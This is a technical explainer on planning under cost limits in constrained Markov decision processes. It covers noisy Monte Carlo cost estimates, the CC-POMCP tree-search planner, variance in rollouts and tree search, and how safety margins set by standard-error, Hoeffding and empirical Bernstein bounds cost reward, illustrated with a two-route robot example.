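# Noisy Monte Carlo cost estimates and over-cautious planning under safety constraints

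## Planning under a cost limit with simulated futures

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a series of decisions with random outcomes, in which an agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit. It is a standard way to express safety requirements in planning and reinforcement learning. The cost might represent collisions or late deliveries, and the limit is the most the operator will accept on average.

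Planners can't compute that expected cost exactly in large problems, so they often simulate many possible futures and average the cost over them. These averages are noisy. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) observed that CC-POMCP, a planner from 2018, stayed further below the limit than it had to and lost reward as a result. They attributed this to the noise. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) also found CC-POMCP over-cautious, but attributed this to its search procedure.

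### The model and its limit

A CMDP has states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Every step also yields a reward $R$ and a cost $C$. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns to each situation an action or a set of probabilities over actions. With $\hat c$ for the cost limit, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; V_R^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \hat c .$$

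The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision three steps from now with a cost of 1 adds about 0.86 to the discounted total.

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all random outcomes, so the limit applies to the average cost, not to each run. Kurečka and colleagues point out that a fifty-fifty gamble that costs $C$ when lost adds at least $C/2$ to the expected cost, even when the agent wins. For some uses, limiting the average is too weak a guarantee. One reviewer of the CC-POMCP paper, which NIPS accepted in 2018, objected that a rescue drone must never run out of battery, and that an approximate search cannot guarantee even the average.

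As a running example, a robot has to cross a building by one of two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has an 8% chance of a collision, which has a cost of 1. The long route earns 7 and has a 1% chance of the same collision. The expected costs are therefore 0.08 and 0.01. Both are within the cost limit of 0.10, so the right decision is to take the short route every time. However, the robot's planner doesn't know the collision probabilities and has to estimate the expected costs with a simulator.

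### Rollouts and the averaged cost

A rollout is one simulated future, played from a given state to the end or to a fixed horizon. The planner needs very little for this, only a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, a reward and a cost. If the $i$-th of $n$ rollouts has total discounted cost $C_i$, the Monte Carlo cost estimate is the plain average

$$\hat V_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i .$$

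Each simulated rollout has a cost of 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it doesn't, so the estimated cost of a route is the number of collisions divided by the number of rollouts. Suppose the planner simulates the short route 25 times. Two collisions give an estimate of 0.08, which is the route's true expected cost. Three give 0.12, so a single extra collision makes the better route appear to break the limit.

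### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

In a Markov decision process without a cost limit, the agent never needs to randomise, because the value of a random choice between two actions is a weighted average of their values and cannot exceed the higher one. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. The argument fails under a cost limit, and the agent may need to randomise. One reviewer of CC-POMCP was surprised by this and asked for a small example.

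If the robot's cost limit drops from 0.10 to 0.05, the short route, with a cost of 0.08, exceeds it. The long route's cost of 0.01 is only a fifth of the limit. A robot that takes the short route with probability $p$ and the long route otherwise has an expected cost of $0.08p + 0.01(1-p)$, which reaches 0.05 at $p = 4/7$. Its expected reward is then about 8.71, compared with 7 for always taking the long route, the best fixed choice within the limit. Kurečka and colleagues use the same calculation inside their planner. When one option has a cost $c_l$ below the limit $\hat c$ and another has a cost $c_h$ above it, the planner chooses the higher-cost option with probability $(\hat c - c_l)/(c_h - c_l)$.

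Planning under a cost limit requires little randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomisation would use. In a finite problem with a single cost limit, such a policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and takes a fixed action in every other state. At the original limit of 0.10, the robot doesn't need to randomise because the better route is already within the limit.

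### Monte Carlo tree search

A planner can compare two routes by averaging rollouts. For long sequences of decisions, it must also choose which sequences to simulate, since it cannot try them all. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) does this by growing a tree of possible action sequences. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, credit its popularity to its success in computer Go. The tree starts as a single root node representing the present situation. Each iteration then has four stages.

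In selection, the planner walks down the existing tree and at each node $h$ picks the action $a$ with the highest score

$$Q_R(h,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}} .$$

Here $Q_R(h,a)$ is the average reward in earlier simulations that took action $a$ at this node, $N(h)$ counts visits to the node, and $N(h,a)$ counts how often the search tried $a$ there. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried less often, and the constant $\kappa$ sets its size. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the expansion stage adds a new node, and the planner plays a rollout from there under a simple default policy. In the backup stage, it carries the result back up the path to the root and updates the average at every node. After many iterations, the tree is deep where actions looked promising and shallow elsewhere. The planner uses the averages at the root to choose one real action,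 observes what happens, and starts searching again from the new situation.

None of this accounts for cost. The obvious fix is to average cost alongside reward, giving each action a cost estimate $Q_C(h,a)$, and to forbid any action whose estimate exceeds the limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) rejected this approach in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. They argued that an acceptable policy's estimate may exceed the limit during the search, and that a planner that discards the policy for that reason is too conservative. The idea that errors in sampled costs lead to lost reward therefore dates back to the first tree search for constrained POMDPs, CC-POMCP, which was designed partly to avoid this loss.

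### How CC-POMCP works

CC-POMCP (cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning) handles problems in which the agent observes the true state imperfectly. It also applies to ordinary CMDPs, where Parthasarathy and colleagues call it CC-MCP. It penalizes costly actions instead of forbidding them.

The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. During the search, the planner ranks actions by a penalised value, reward minus price times cost:

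$$Q_\lambda(h,a) = Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(h,a),$$

with the usual bonus for neglected actions on top. For the robot, given the true chances, the short route is worth $10 - 0.08\lambda$ and the long route $7 - 0.01\lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 3/0.07$, or about 43. Below that price the planner prefers the short route and above it the long one.

Everything then depends on finding the right price. Lee and colleagues showed that the best $\lambda$ minimises a convex function made of straight pieces, so a planner can reach it by moving downhill, and that the gap between expected cost and limit gives the direction. CC-POMCP starts from a random $\lambda$. After every simulation it picks the action $a$ that currently looks best at the root $h_0$, reads off that action's cost estimate and sets

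$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha_n\,\big(Q_C(h_0,a) - \hat c\big),$$

where $\alpha_n$ is a step size that shrinks as the search goes on. An estimate above the limit raises the price, and an estimate below it lowers the price. The planner also keeps $\lambda$ between zero and an upper bound that depends on the range of possible rewards and on how far below the limit some policy can stay.

With the limit at 0.10 and accurate estimates, the weight on cost falls to zero whichever route the planner currently prefers, because both cost less than the limit, and the robot takes the short route. If the estimate for the short route is 0.12 instead, each update raises the weight by the step size times 0.02. One bad estimate therefore does not change the decision unless the weight was already close to the value at which the robot switches routes, or the steps are large. CC-POMCP differs in this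 from the simple ban, which rules out the short route after one estimate of 0.12.

The last part of the algorithm chooses randomly between actions. At a limit of 0.05, the penalty weight rises while the short route is ahead and falls while the long route is ahead, so it settles near 43, where the two routes have equal penalised values. A planner that always took the higher penalised value would flip between a route that breaks the limit and a route that leaves most of it unused. Because sampled values are never exactly equal even when the true ones are, CC-POMCP collects all actions whose penalised values lie within a tolerance of the best one. The tolerance narrows as the planner samples the actions more often. A small linear programme then chooses the probabilities of these actions so that their average estimated cost is as close as possible to the limit. It penalises averages on either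 side of the limit, so this step does not favour caution. For the robot, it gives the same 4/7 as before.

After the agent acts, the planner must work out how much of the allowance remains. It subtracts two amounts from the limit. The first is the cost of the step just taken, multiplied by the probability of choosing that action. The second is the expected cost of the actions the coin might have chosen instead, each weighted by its probability. The planner then divides the result by the probability of the chosen action and by the discount factor. In the robot's case, again with a limit of 0.05, the allowance left for the journey is 0.08 if the coin comes up "short" and 0.01 if it comes up "long".

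Lee and colleagues also proved that the multiplier $\lambda$ approaches its best value as the number of simulations grows without limit. The proof relies on the planner resetting its search tree after each update to $\lambda$, and on the errors in the tree's cost averages shrinking at a known rate. The published algorithm, however, updates $\lambda$ after every simulation and never resets the tree. A real search also stops after seconds, and its sampled costs affect the decision through the penalised value, $\lambda$ and the final probabilities.

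### The 2018 experiments

Lee and colleagues first tested CC-POMCP on a toy problem with a cost limit of 0.95, in which every deterministic policy either exceeds the limit or falls short of the best reward. CC-POMCP converged to the optimal randomised policy. For comparison, they also ran the simple ban, which picks an action at random whenever it has forbidden all of them. It converged to the best deterministic policy.

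The next test was Rocksample, a standard problem in which a rover on a grid has to find out which rocks are good, collect them and leave. Rocksample(5,7) is a 5-by-5 grid with seven rocks. Using the sensor costs 1, as does any action with a negative reward, and the limit on total discounted cost is 1. The last test was the video game Pong, where the cost grows as the player's paddle gets farther from the centre of the screen.

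| Task | Cost limit | Average cost of CC-POMCP | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample(5,7) | 1 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Rocksample(7,8) | 1 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Rocksample(11,11) | 1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Rocksample(15,15) | 1 | 0.69 | 69% |
| Pong | 100 | 99.88 | 100% |
| Pong | 50 | 49.95 | 100% |
| Pong | 30 | 30.40 | 101% |
| Pong | 20 | 25.36 | 127% |

The planner's caution varied between problems. In Pong, its cost came right up to the limit, and went well over it at the tightest setting. Its average result fell from a 20.7–1.4 win at a limit of 100 to a 20.1–2.2 loss at a limit of 20. In Rocksample(11,11), it used only a tenth of the allowed cost. Lee and colleagues wanted to show that a tree search could handle problems of this size at all, and they counted the Rocksample result as a success because the cost was under the limit.

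The simple ban far exceeded the cost limit on Rocksample, where its average cost was between 12 and 17 against a limit of 1. Early in the search, nearly every action had a cost estimate above the limit, so the planner forbade them all and chose moves at random. Bad cost estimates can evidently make a planner exceed its limit, as well as make it over-cautious, depending on what it does when no action looks acceptable.

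It is unclear how far the tests carry over to other problems. The reviewer who asked for the example of a random policy called Rocksample surprisingly easy, because what the rover learns about one rock has no bearing on the others. The reviewer also thought the Pong task was contrived.

### Measuring conservatism

Conservatism is the reward a policy gives up by staying further below the cost limit than it has to. Showing that a policy is conservative requires both the reward it loses compared with the best policy that respects the limit and its unused allowance, which is the limit minus its true expected cost.

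Unused allowance does not by itself show that a planner is over-cautious. On Rocksample(5,7), Lee and colleagues also ran CALP, a method that computes its policy in advance from a full model of the problem. CALP earned 12.77 at a cost of 0.78, and CC-POMCP earned 11.36 at 0.79. Both left about a fifth of the allowance unused, so the difference in reward cannot be due to CC-POMCP keeping further from the limit. The robot's short route leaves 0.02 of its allowance unused but loses no reward, because there is no better route. A robot that always takes the long route leaves 0.09 unused and loses 3 units of reward. If estimation errors send it the long way in 30% of its journeys, it loses 0.9 on average and its expected cost is 0.059.

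Both numbers also need a check that the planner respected the limit, since a planner can earn more by breaking it. Kurečka and colleagues therefore compare two planners' rewards only on problems where both met the constraint. They ran each planner 300 times per problem and passed it if a statistical test ruled out a true expected cost more than 0.05 above the limit. This leeway is harmless when limits are large, but it would be half the robot's limit of 0.1, so a planner with a true cost of 0.12 could pass.

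Parthasarathy and colleagues report reward, average cost and the number of violations over 100 episodes. The violation count can mislead, because an episode can exceed the limit even when the policy respects it. Each collision has a cost of 1, ten times the robot's limit, so the short route produces about eight violations in 100 journeys and the long route about one, although both satisfy the constraint as the CMDP defines it.

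## Why the total cost of a simulated future varies so much

Out of 100 journeys along the robot's short route, about 92 have a cost of 0 and eight have a cost of 1, so no single journey has the expected cost of 0.08. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the caution of earlier planners to high variance in Monte Carlo cost estimates. That variance depends on how much single rollouts differ from one another and how many of them the planner averages.

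### Episode spread and estimator error

A cost of 1 that occurs with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. For the short route this is $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.0736$, so a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.27. This spread comes from the building and the robot's behaviour. Even if every probability were known exactly, some journeys would end in a collision and others would not. No estimator can remove the spread, and a limit on the average cost doesn't require removing it.

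Unlike the spread of the total cost, the standard error of the estimate shrinks as the planner runs more rollouts, so only computing time limits how small it can get. It equals $0.27/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent rollouts, or 0.027 for 100. The short route's true cost is only 0.02 below the limit of 0.10, so the typical error with 100 rollouts is larger than that gap. In about 18% of searches with 100 rollouts, 11 or more end in a collision and the estimate exceeds the limit. With 25 rollouts, this happens in about 32% of searches. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the gap, takes about 740 rollouts, and even then the estimate exceeds the limit in 2 or 3% of searches.

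Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, drew the same distinction. They call the spread between episodes "internal variance" and the error from limited data "parametric variance". One of their examples is a mail-order firm deciding which customers should receive a catalogue. With 1.72 million customers, individual differences average out, so the firm cares only about the error in its estimate of the mean. They split the firm's records into segments and estimated the profit per customer from each one. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 35 cents when a segment held 0.66 million transactions, and 16 cents when it held 16.26 million, against a value of $5.88. With 25 times as much data, the error was 2.2 times smaller. The square-root rule would have made it five times smaller, but that rule assumes independent samples, and purchases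 by one firm's customers may not be independent.

### How variance builds up along a rollout

Most rollouts involve more than one chance event. *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Sobel, 1982) gives a formula for how the uncertainty of each step adds to the uncertainty of the total. Sobel wrote it for rewards, but it also holds for costs.

Fix a policy and let $G(s)$ be the total discounted cost of a rollout from state $s$, with mean $v(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2(s)$. The first step costs $C$ and leads to a next state $s'$, so

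$$G(s) = C + \gamma\, G(s').$$

Now split the uncertainty into what the first step settles and what remains open afterwards. For any two random quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid Y)\big].$$

Let $X$ be the total cost $G(s)$ and let $Y$ be the outcome of the first step, meaning $C$ and $s'$ together. Once the outcome is known, the expected total is $C + \gamma v(s')$. The uncertainty that remains is that of $\gamma G(s')$, because in a Markov process the future depends on the past only through the current state. Its variance is $\gamma^2\sigma^2(s')$, since multiplying a random quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. Putting the two parts together gives

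$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(C + \gamma v(s')\big) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(s')\big].$$

The variance at a state is therefore the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the sum of the immediate cost and the discounted value of the next state. The second is the discount squared times the expected variance at the next state. For a rollout that stops at a fixed horizon, the variance is zero at the end, and earlier variances are calculated backwards from there.

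We can check this with the robot that tosses a coin between its routes. At a limit of 0.05 it takes the short route with probability 4/7, and discounting plays no role. The toss selects a route with an expected cost of either 0.08 or 0.01, which contributes a variance of $(0.07)^2 \times \tfrac47 \times \tfrac37 = 0.0012$. The routes' own variances, 0.0736 and 0.0099, average 0.0463 when weighted by the probability of taking each route. The sum is 0.0475, which is exactly the variance of a collision with an overall probability of 0.05. Randomising between actions accounts for only about 2.5% of this total, and the rest comes from the collisions.

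In Sobel's numerical example, which uses a discount factor of 0.5, a process in a waiting state earns nothing and has a 20% chance at each step of moving to a state that pays 10 per step forever, which is worth 20. Each payment is fixed once the state is known, so the total varies only because the length of the wait is random. The total has a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 13.89, so its standard deviation, 3.73, is larger than its mean. A different action in the waiting state guarantees a total of 3. Two policies can therefore have nearly the same expected total but differ greatly in how hard that total is to estimate by simulation.

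A planner can't reduce the variance of the total simply by choosing low-variance continuations. Sobel constructed two continuation plans that both have zero variance from either of two states. The first is worth 1 or 2 depending on the state, and the second is worth 0 or 2. When he put the same random step before each plan, the total had four times the variance under the second plan, because its values in the two states were further apart.

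The way a simulator implements discounting also affects the noise. Some simulators multiply later costs by $\gamma$, while others end the rollout with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step and add up the costs undiscounted. Both methods give the same expected total, but *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that multiplying gives the lower variance. For example, if every step costs exactly 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, multiplying gives a total of 20 every time, while random stopping gives a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 19.5, due entirely to the varying length of the rollouts.

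### Long horizons and correlated costs

How fast the variance grows with the length of a rollout depends on whether costs at different steps occur together. Suppose a rollout has $T$ steps, each with cost variance $\sigma_1^2$, and every pair of steps has correlation $\rho$. Without discounting, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\Big) = T\sigma_1^2\,\big[1 + (T-1)\rho\big].$$

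The variance of the total cost grows in proportion to $T$ when the steps are independent ($\rho = 0$) and in proportion to $T^2$ when they are perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$).

If a rollout has 100 steps and each has a 10% chance of costing 1, the expected total cost is 10. The standard deviation of the total is 3 if the steps are independent. If one event at the start decides all of them, the total is either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 30. A correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of steps gives a standard deviation of 9.9, and it would then take about 11 times as many rollouts to match the standard error of the independent case.

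Correlation between costs at different steps is common in planning problems because states persist. A robot that strays into a crowded corridor incurs a cost at every step until it leaves. In the Pong task that Lee and colleagues used, cost depends on the paddle's distance from the centre, and a paddle near the edge in one frame is likely to be near the edge in the next. Costs can also be negatively correlated. If a collision ends the rollout, there can be no costs at later steps, so the total can never exceed 1 however long the horizon is.

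Discounting limits how large the variance can grow, but the limit is much higher when costs are correlated across steps. Over an infinite horizon, the total variance is $\sigma_1^2/(1-\gamma^2)$ if the costs are independent and $\sigma_1^2/(1-\gamma)^2$ if they are perfectly correlated. At $\gamma = 0.95$, these are about 10 and 400 times the variance of a single step, so perfectly correlated costs require about 39 times as many rollouts for the same standard error.

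### Rare costs

Safety costs are often rare, and rarity makes them hard to estimate for a different reason. The average of $n$ independent rollouts estimates the probability $p$ of an event with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}} .$$

As $p$ gets smaller, the spread of a single rollout shrinks more slowly than $p$ does. A relative error of 10% requires $n = 100(1-p)/p$ rollouts.

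| Probability of the event | Standard deviation of one rollout | Rollouts for 10% relative error | Chance that 100 rollouts contain no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 900 | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9,900 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 99,900 | 90% |

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn against judging an estimator by its variance alone. They study limits on the probability of a high-cost episode and use relative variance, the square of the relative standard error. When an event of probability $p$ is estimated from $N$ episodes, the relative variance is of order $1/(pN)$. For estimates built from the mean and variance of the cost, $p$ is the probability that an episode has any cost at all. In one of their test problems, a simulated walking robot incurs a cost for battery use at every step, so every episode contributes information about the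 cost. Where only a few episodes contain a cost, most of the simulation effort produces zeros.

Whether the relative error matters depends on the limit. If the robot's limit is 0.10 and a route has a collision probability of 0.001, even a crude estimate shows that the route is safe. Estimation is harder when an event is rare but so severe that its expected cost is still close to the limit. Suppose the short route has a 0.08% chance of an accident that costs 100, instead of an 8% chance of a collision that costs 1. The expected cost is still 0.08 and the limit is still 0.10, but the standard deviation of a rollout rises from 0.27 to 2.8. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 then takes about 80,000 rollouts instead of 740. Sampling methods that simulate the rare event more often and then reweight the results can reduce the number of rollouts needed.

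The error also becomes lopsided. With 100 rollouts of this route, about 92% of searches include no accident and estimate the cost as zero. In the other 8%, a single accident is enough to raise the estimate to 1, ten times the limit. Because a dangerous route usually appears to have no cost, it isn't obvious that a planner using these estimates would err towards caution.

### What tree search adds

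The standard error formulas assume that all rollouts start in the same state, follow the same policy and don't influence each other. Tree search violates all three assumptions at the nodes where it makes most of its choices.

The number of visits per node falls quickly with depth. Suppose a search has 10,000 simulations, every node offers four actions, and every action has two equally likely outcomes. If the search spread its simulations evenly, a node one step below the root would receive 1,250 visits. A node three steps down would receive about 20, and a node four steps down two or three. For a collision probability of 0.08, 20 visits give a standard error of 0.06. With two visits, the estimated probability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A real search visits promising branches more often, which leaves even fewer visits for the rest.

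Problems with imperfect observation, for which Lee and colleagues designed CC-POMCP, are harder because the tree also branches on what the agent observes. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, handle the discrete case by assuming that every possible observation has at least a minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.05, an action leads to at most 20 branches. With continuous observations, such as distance readings, two simulations almost never produce the same value, so each would create its own branch. Their planner therefore groups similar readings into cells around representative values so that they share samples, but treating different readings as the same adds an error.

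The averages at the root still rest on thousands of simulations. Estimates based on few simulations deeper in the tree affect them because the search uses those estimates to choose actions, and its choices determine which futures the root averages. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), an analysis of tree search with continuous actions, explains that the policies that choose actions at lower nodes also change throughout the search, so the results reaching the nodes above them drift. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) attributes the drift to the same cause in a planner that works with costs and gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

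Suppose the robot reaches its two routes through a hallway, and the search has visited the hallway node 100 times, trying the short route 40 times and the long route 60 times. The node's expected average cost is then $0.4 \times 0.08 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.038$. This is 0.028 too high if the search settles on the long route, and 0.042 too low if it settles on the short one. More visits to the preferred route gradually dilute the old samples, but the search never discards them.

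For rewards, this mixture always biases the estimate downward. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) point out in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that averaging over all tried actions underestimates the value of the best one, while taking the maximum of the noisy averages overestimates it. They use a power mean, which lies between the two. For costs, the bias can go either way, as the hallway example shows, because the actions the search tries and abandons may be more dangerous or safer than the one it keeps.

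Samples at a node also depend on each other, because early results affect later choices. If every pair of $n$ samples has a small correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}[1+(n-1)\rho]$, by the same calculation as for correlated steps. With $\rho = 0.01$, 1,000 rollouts of the short route have a standard error of 0.028, about the same as 91 independent ones. A planner using the usual formula for independent samples would estimate the error at 0.009.

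This dependence misled even the theory of tree search. The selection rule with a logarithmic bonus, known as UCT, came with a convergence proof in 2006. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof relies on an independence condition that doesn't hold. The proof had assumed that large errors become exponentially rare, as they do for averages of independent samples. For independent costs between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

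$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\text{error}| \ge z/\sqrt{n}\big) \le 2e^{-2z^2}.$$

For tree search, Shah and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound of the form

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\text{error}| \ge z/\sqrt{n}\big) \le \beta/z^{\xi},$$

with constants $\beta$ and $\xi$ that depend on the problem and the depth of the node. Doubling $z$ from 2 to 4 divides Hoeffding's bound by more than ten billion. With $\xi = 5$ it divides the tree search bound by 32. Both are upper limits, so actual errors may be smaller. Shah and colleagues note, however, that earlier work had already ruled out exponential bounds for this kind of selection rule in a much simpler setting, with a single decision and independent rewards.

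The guarantee also weakens further up the tree. In their analysis, each level turns the exponent $\xi$ into $\xi/4 - 1$, so an exponent of 100 at the leaves becomes 24, then 5, then 0.25. To compensate, the proof starts with a sufficiently large exponent at the leaves, which makes the constant $\beta$ larger. The proof also requires a different exploration bonus, proportional to $N(h)^{1/4}/\sqrt{N(h,a)}$. This bonus grows faster with the number of visits than the logarithmic one, so the search runs more simulations of actions that it doesn't currently rate best.

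With this change, Shah and colleagues showed that after $n$ simulations of a tree of depth $H$, the expected value estimate at the root satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n] - V^*\big| \le \gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $V^*$ is the true optimal value and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the values used at the leaves. The average of $n$ independent rollouts under a fixed policy is correct in expectation for any $n$. A tree search estimate may be off even in expectation, by an amount for which the proven bound shrinks no faster than the random error of an ordinary average.

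The term $\gamma^H\varepsilon_0$ doesn't depend on $n$, so it is a bias. It arises because rollouts beyond the tree follow a simple default policy, which differs from what the agent will do. At $\gamma = 0.95$, 60% of the error at the leaves remains with a tree of depth 10, and 8% remains with a tree of depth 50. If the default policy moves at random, it will probably collide more often than the real agent, and the cost estimates will be too high no matter how many rollouts the planner runs.

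The 2019 proof covers problems where actions have predictable results and only the rewards are random. Dam and colleagues obtained the same $n^{-1/2}$ rate for random transitions, and Kong and Indelman proved polynomial bounds for imperfect observation. The known rate for continuous actions is slower, with *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) proving convergence at $n^{-\zeta}$ for some $\zeta$ between 0 and 1/2. If $\zeta$ is 1/4, halving the error takes 16 times as many simulations, compared with four times at $n^{-1/2}$.

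None of these analyses covers a planner that changes its Lagrange multiplier during the search. In CC-POMCP, every update to $\lambda$ changes how the search ranks actions throughout the tree, while the averages still include all samples collected under earlier values of $\lambda$.

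## The view that a safety margin is the right answer to noise

A planner with a noisy cost estimate can mistakenly reject a route that stays within the cost limit, which loses reward, or accept one that exceeds it. The case for a safety margin depends on the second mistake being worse. For a robot, the first mistake means arriving late, while the second means more collisions than its operator agreed to accept.

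Without a margin, the second mistake is common. If a route has a 12% chance of a collision and the limit is 0.10, the average of 100 rollouts is at or below the limit in about a third of searches. Having several routes makes this worse, because the planner takes the most rewarding route that passes, and a route may pass only because its estimate is too low. With ten such routes and independent estimates, at least one passes in 98% of searches.

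A planner with a margin $m$ accepts a route only if

$$\hat V_C + m \le \hat c .$$

With the 95% margin derived below, the 12% route passes in about 4% of searches, and at least one of the ten routes passes in 31% of them.

### Three ways to set the margin

The simplest margin is a multiple of the standard error. The average of many independent rollouts is roughly normally distributed around the true cost, and a normal quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the sampled costs, the one-sided 95% margin is therefore

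$$m = 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

A route above the limit can pass only if its estimate is too low by more than $m$, which should happen in at most 5% of searches.

This assumes that the rollouts are independent, that there are enough of them for the normal approximation to hold, and that $s$ is close to the true spread. The last assumption fails when a sample has too few collisions by chance, which makes both the estimate and the margin too small. Six collisions in 100 rollouts give an estimate of 0.06 and a margin of 0.039, which add up to just under the limit of 0.10, so the route passes. A route with a true cost barely above 0.10 has six or fewer collisions in about 12% of searches, more than twice the intended 5%.

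Rare, severe costs cause a much larger error. Suppose a route has a 0.2% chance of an accident that costs 100, so its expected cost is 0.20, twice the limit. In 82% of searches, none of the 100 rollouts contains an accident. The estimated cost and the sample spread are then both zero, so the margin is also zero and the route passes the safety check.

Hoeffding's inequality, the earlier bound for independent samples, avoids both problems because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If each total cost lies between 0 and a known maximum $b$, the probability that the average falls short of the true cost by $m$ or more is at most $e^{-2nm^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to the tolerated error probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

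$$m = b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For collisions that cost 1, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 rollouts, the margin is 0.122. This margin is larger than the robot's limit, so the planner would reject every route, even one with no simulated collisions.

Hoeffding's margin is large because it allows for the worst possible spread between 0 and $b$. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance $s^2$ instead. In a standard version,

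$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

The first term is again a multiple of the standard error. The second allows for the chance that the sample missed large, rare costs, and it shrinks faster than the first as $n$ grows. The bound still requires independent rollouts and a known maximum cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses an expression of the same form, with different constants, to account for errors in a learned model of the environment.

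For the robot's short route, whose true standard deviation is 0.27, the three methods give these 95% margins:

| Rollouts | Multiple of standard error | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The empirical Bernstein margin is the largest at 100 rollouts and falls below Hoeffding's by 500. Its advantage is far greater when costs are rare and severe. If the short route has a 0.08% chance of an accident that costs 100, reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 37 million rollouts with Hoeffding's bound and about 225,000 with empirical Bernstein.

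None of these margins is strictly valid for averages from a search tree, because the rollouts are not independent. The polynomial bound of Shah and colleagues applies there, but its constants depend on the problem and a planner would seldom know them. A margin for random error also does not correct for bias, although a planner that uses a learned estimate can calibrate its threshold against simulated outcomes.

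### How the margin turns noise into lost reward

With 100 rollouts, the short route's typical estimate of 0.08 plus the margin of 0.045 is 0.125. This exceeds the limit of 0.10, so the robot takes the long route and loses 3 units of reward. The short route passes only when six or fewer rollouts end in a collision, which happens in about 30% of searches. The robot therefore loses an average of 2.1 units per journey, even though the short route is within the limit.

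More rollouts reduce the loss. The route has an even chance of passing when the margin equals the 0.02 gap between its true cost and the limit, which takes $(1.645 \times 0.271/0.02)^2$ rollouts, or about 500. For a 95% chance, the gap must cover both the margin and an overestimate of the same size, so the standard error has to be half as large. That takes four times as many rollouts, about 2,000. With Hoeffding's bound, the planner needs about 3,700 rollouts just to reduce the margin to 0.02.

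The number of rollouts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. A route with a true cost of 0.095 needs about 9,300 for a 50% chance of passing. A plan that uses the whole allowance passes in about 5% of searches however many rollouts the planner runs, because it passes only when its estimate is too low by at least the full margin. Optimal randomised policies, such as the robot's coin toss at a limit of 0.05, use the whole allowance.

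Safety margins are the most direct way that variance reduces reward. Noisier cost estimates lead to a larger margin, which excludes more good plans. Extra computing time reduces the noise, so the margin shrinks and excludes fewer of them. But this applies only to planners that add a margin. CC-POMCP compares its cost estimate with the limit without adding one, so its caution needs another explanation.

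A planner that can randomise loses less. If it subtracts a fixed 0.045 from the limit, the effective limit is 0.055, and the robot can take the short route with probability 0.64. The robot then earns 8.93 on average, so it loses about 1.1 instead of 3.

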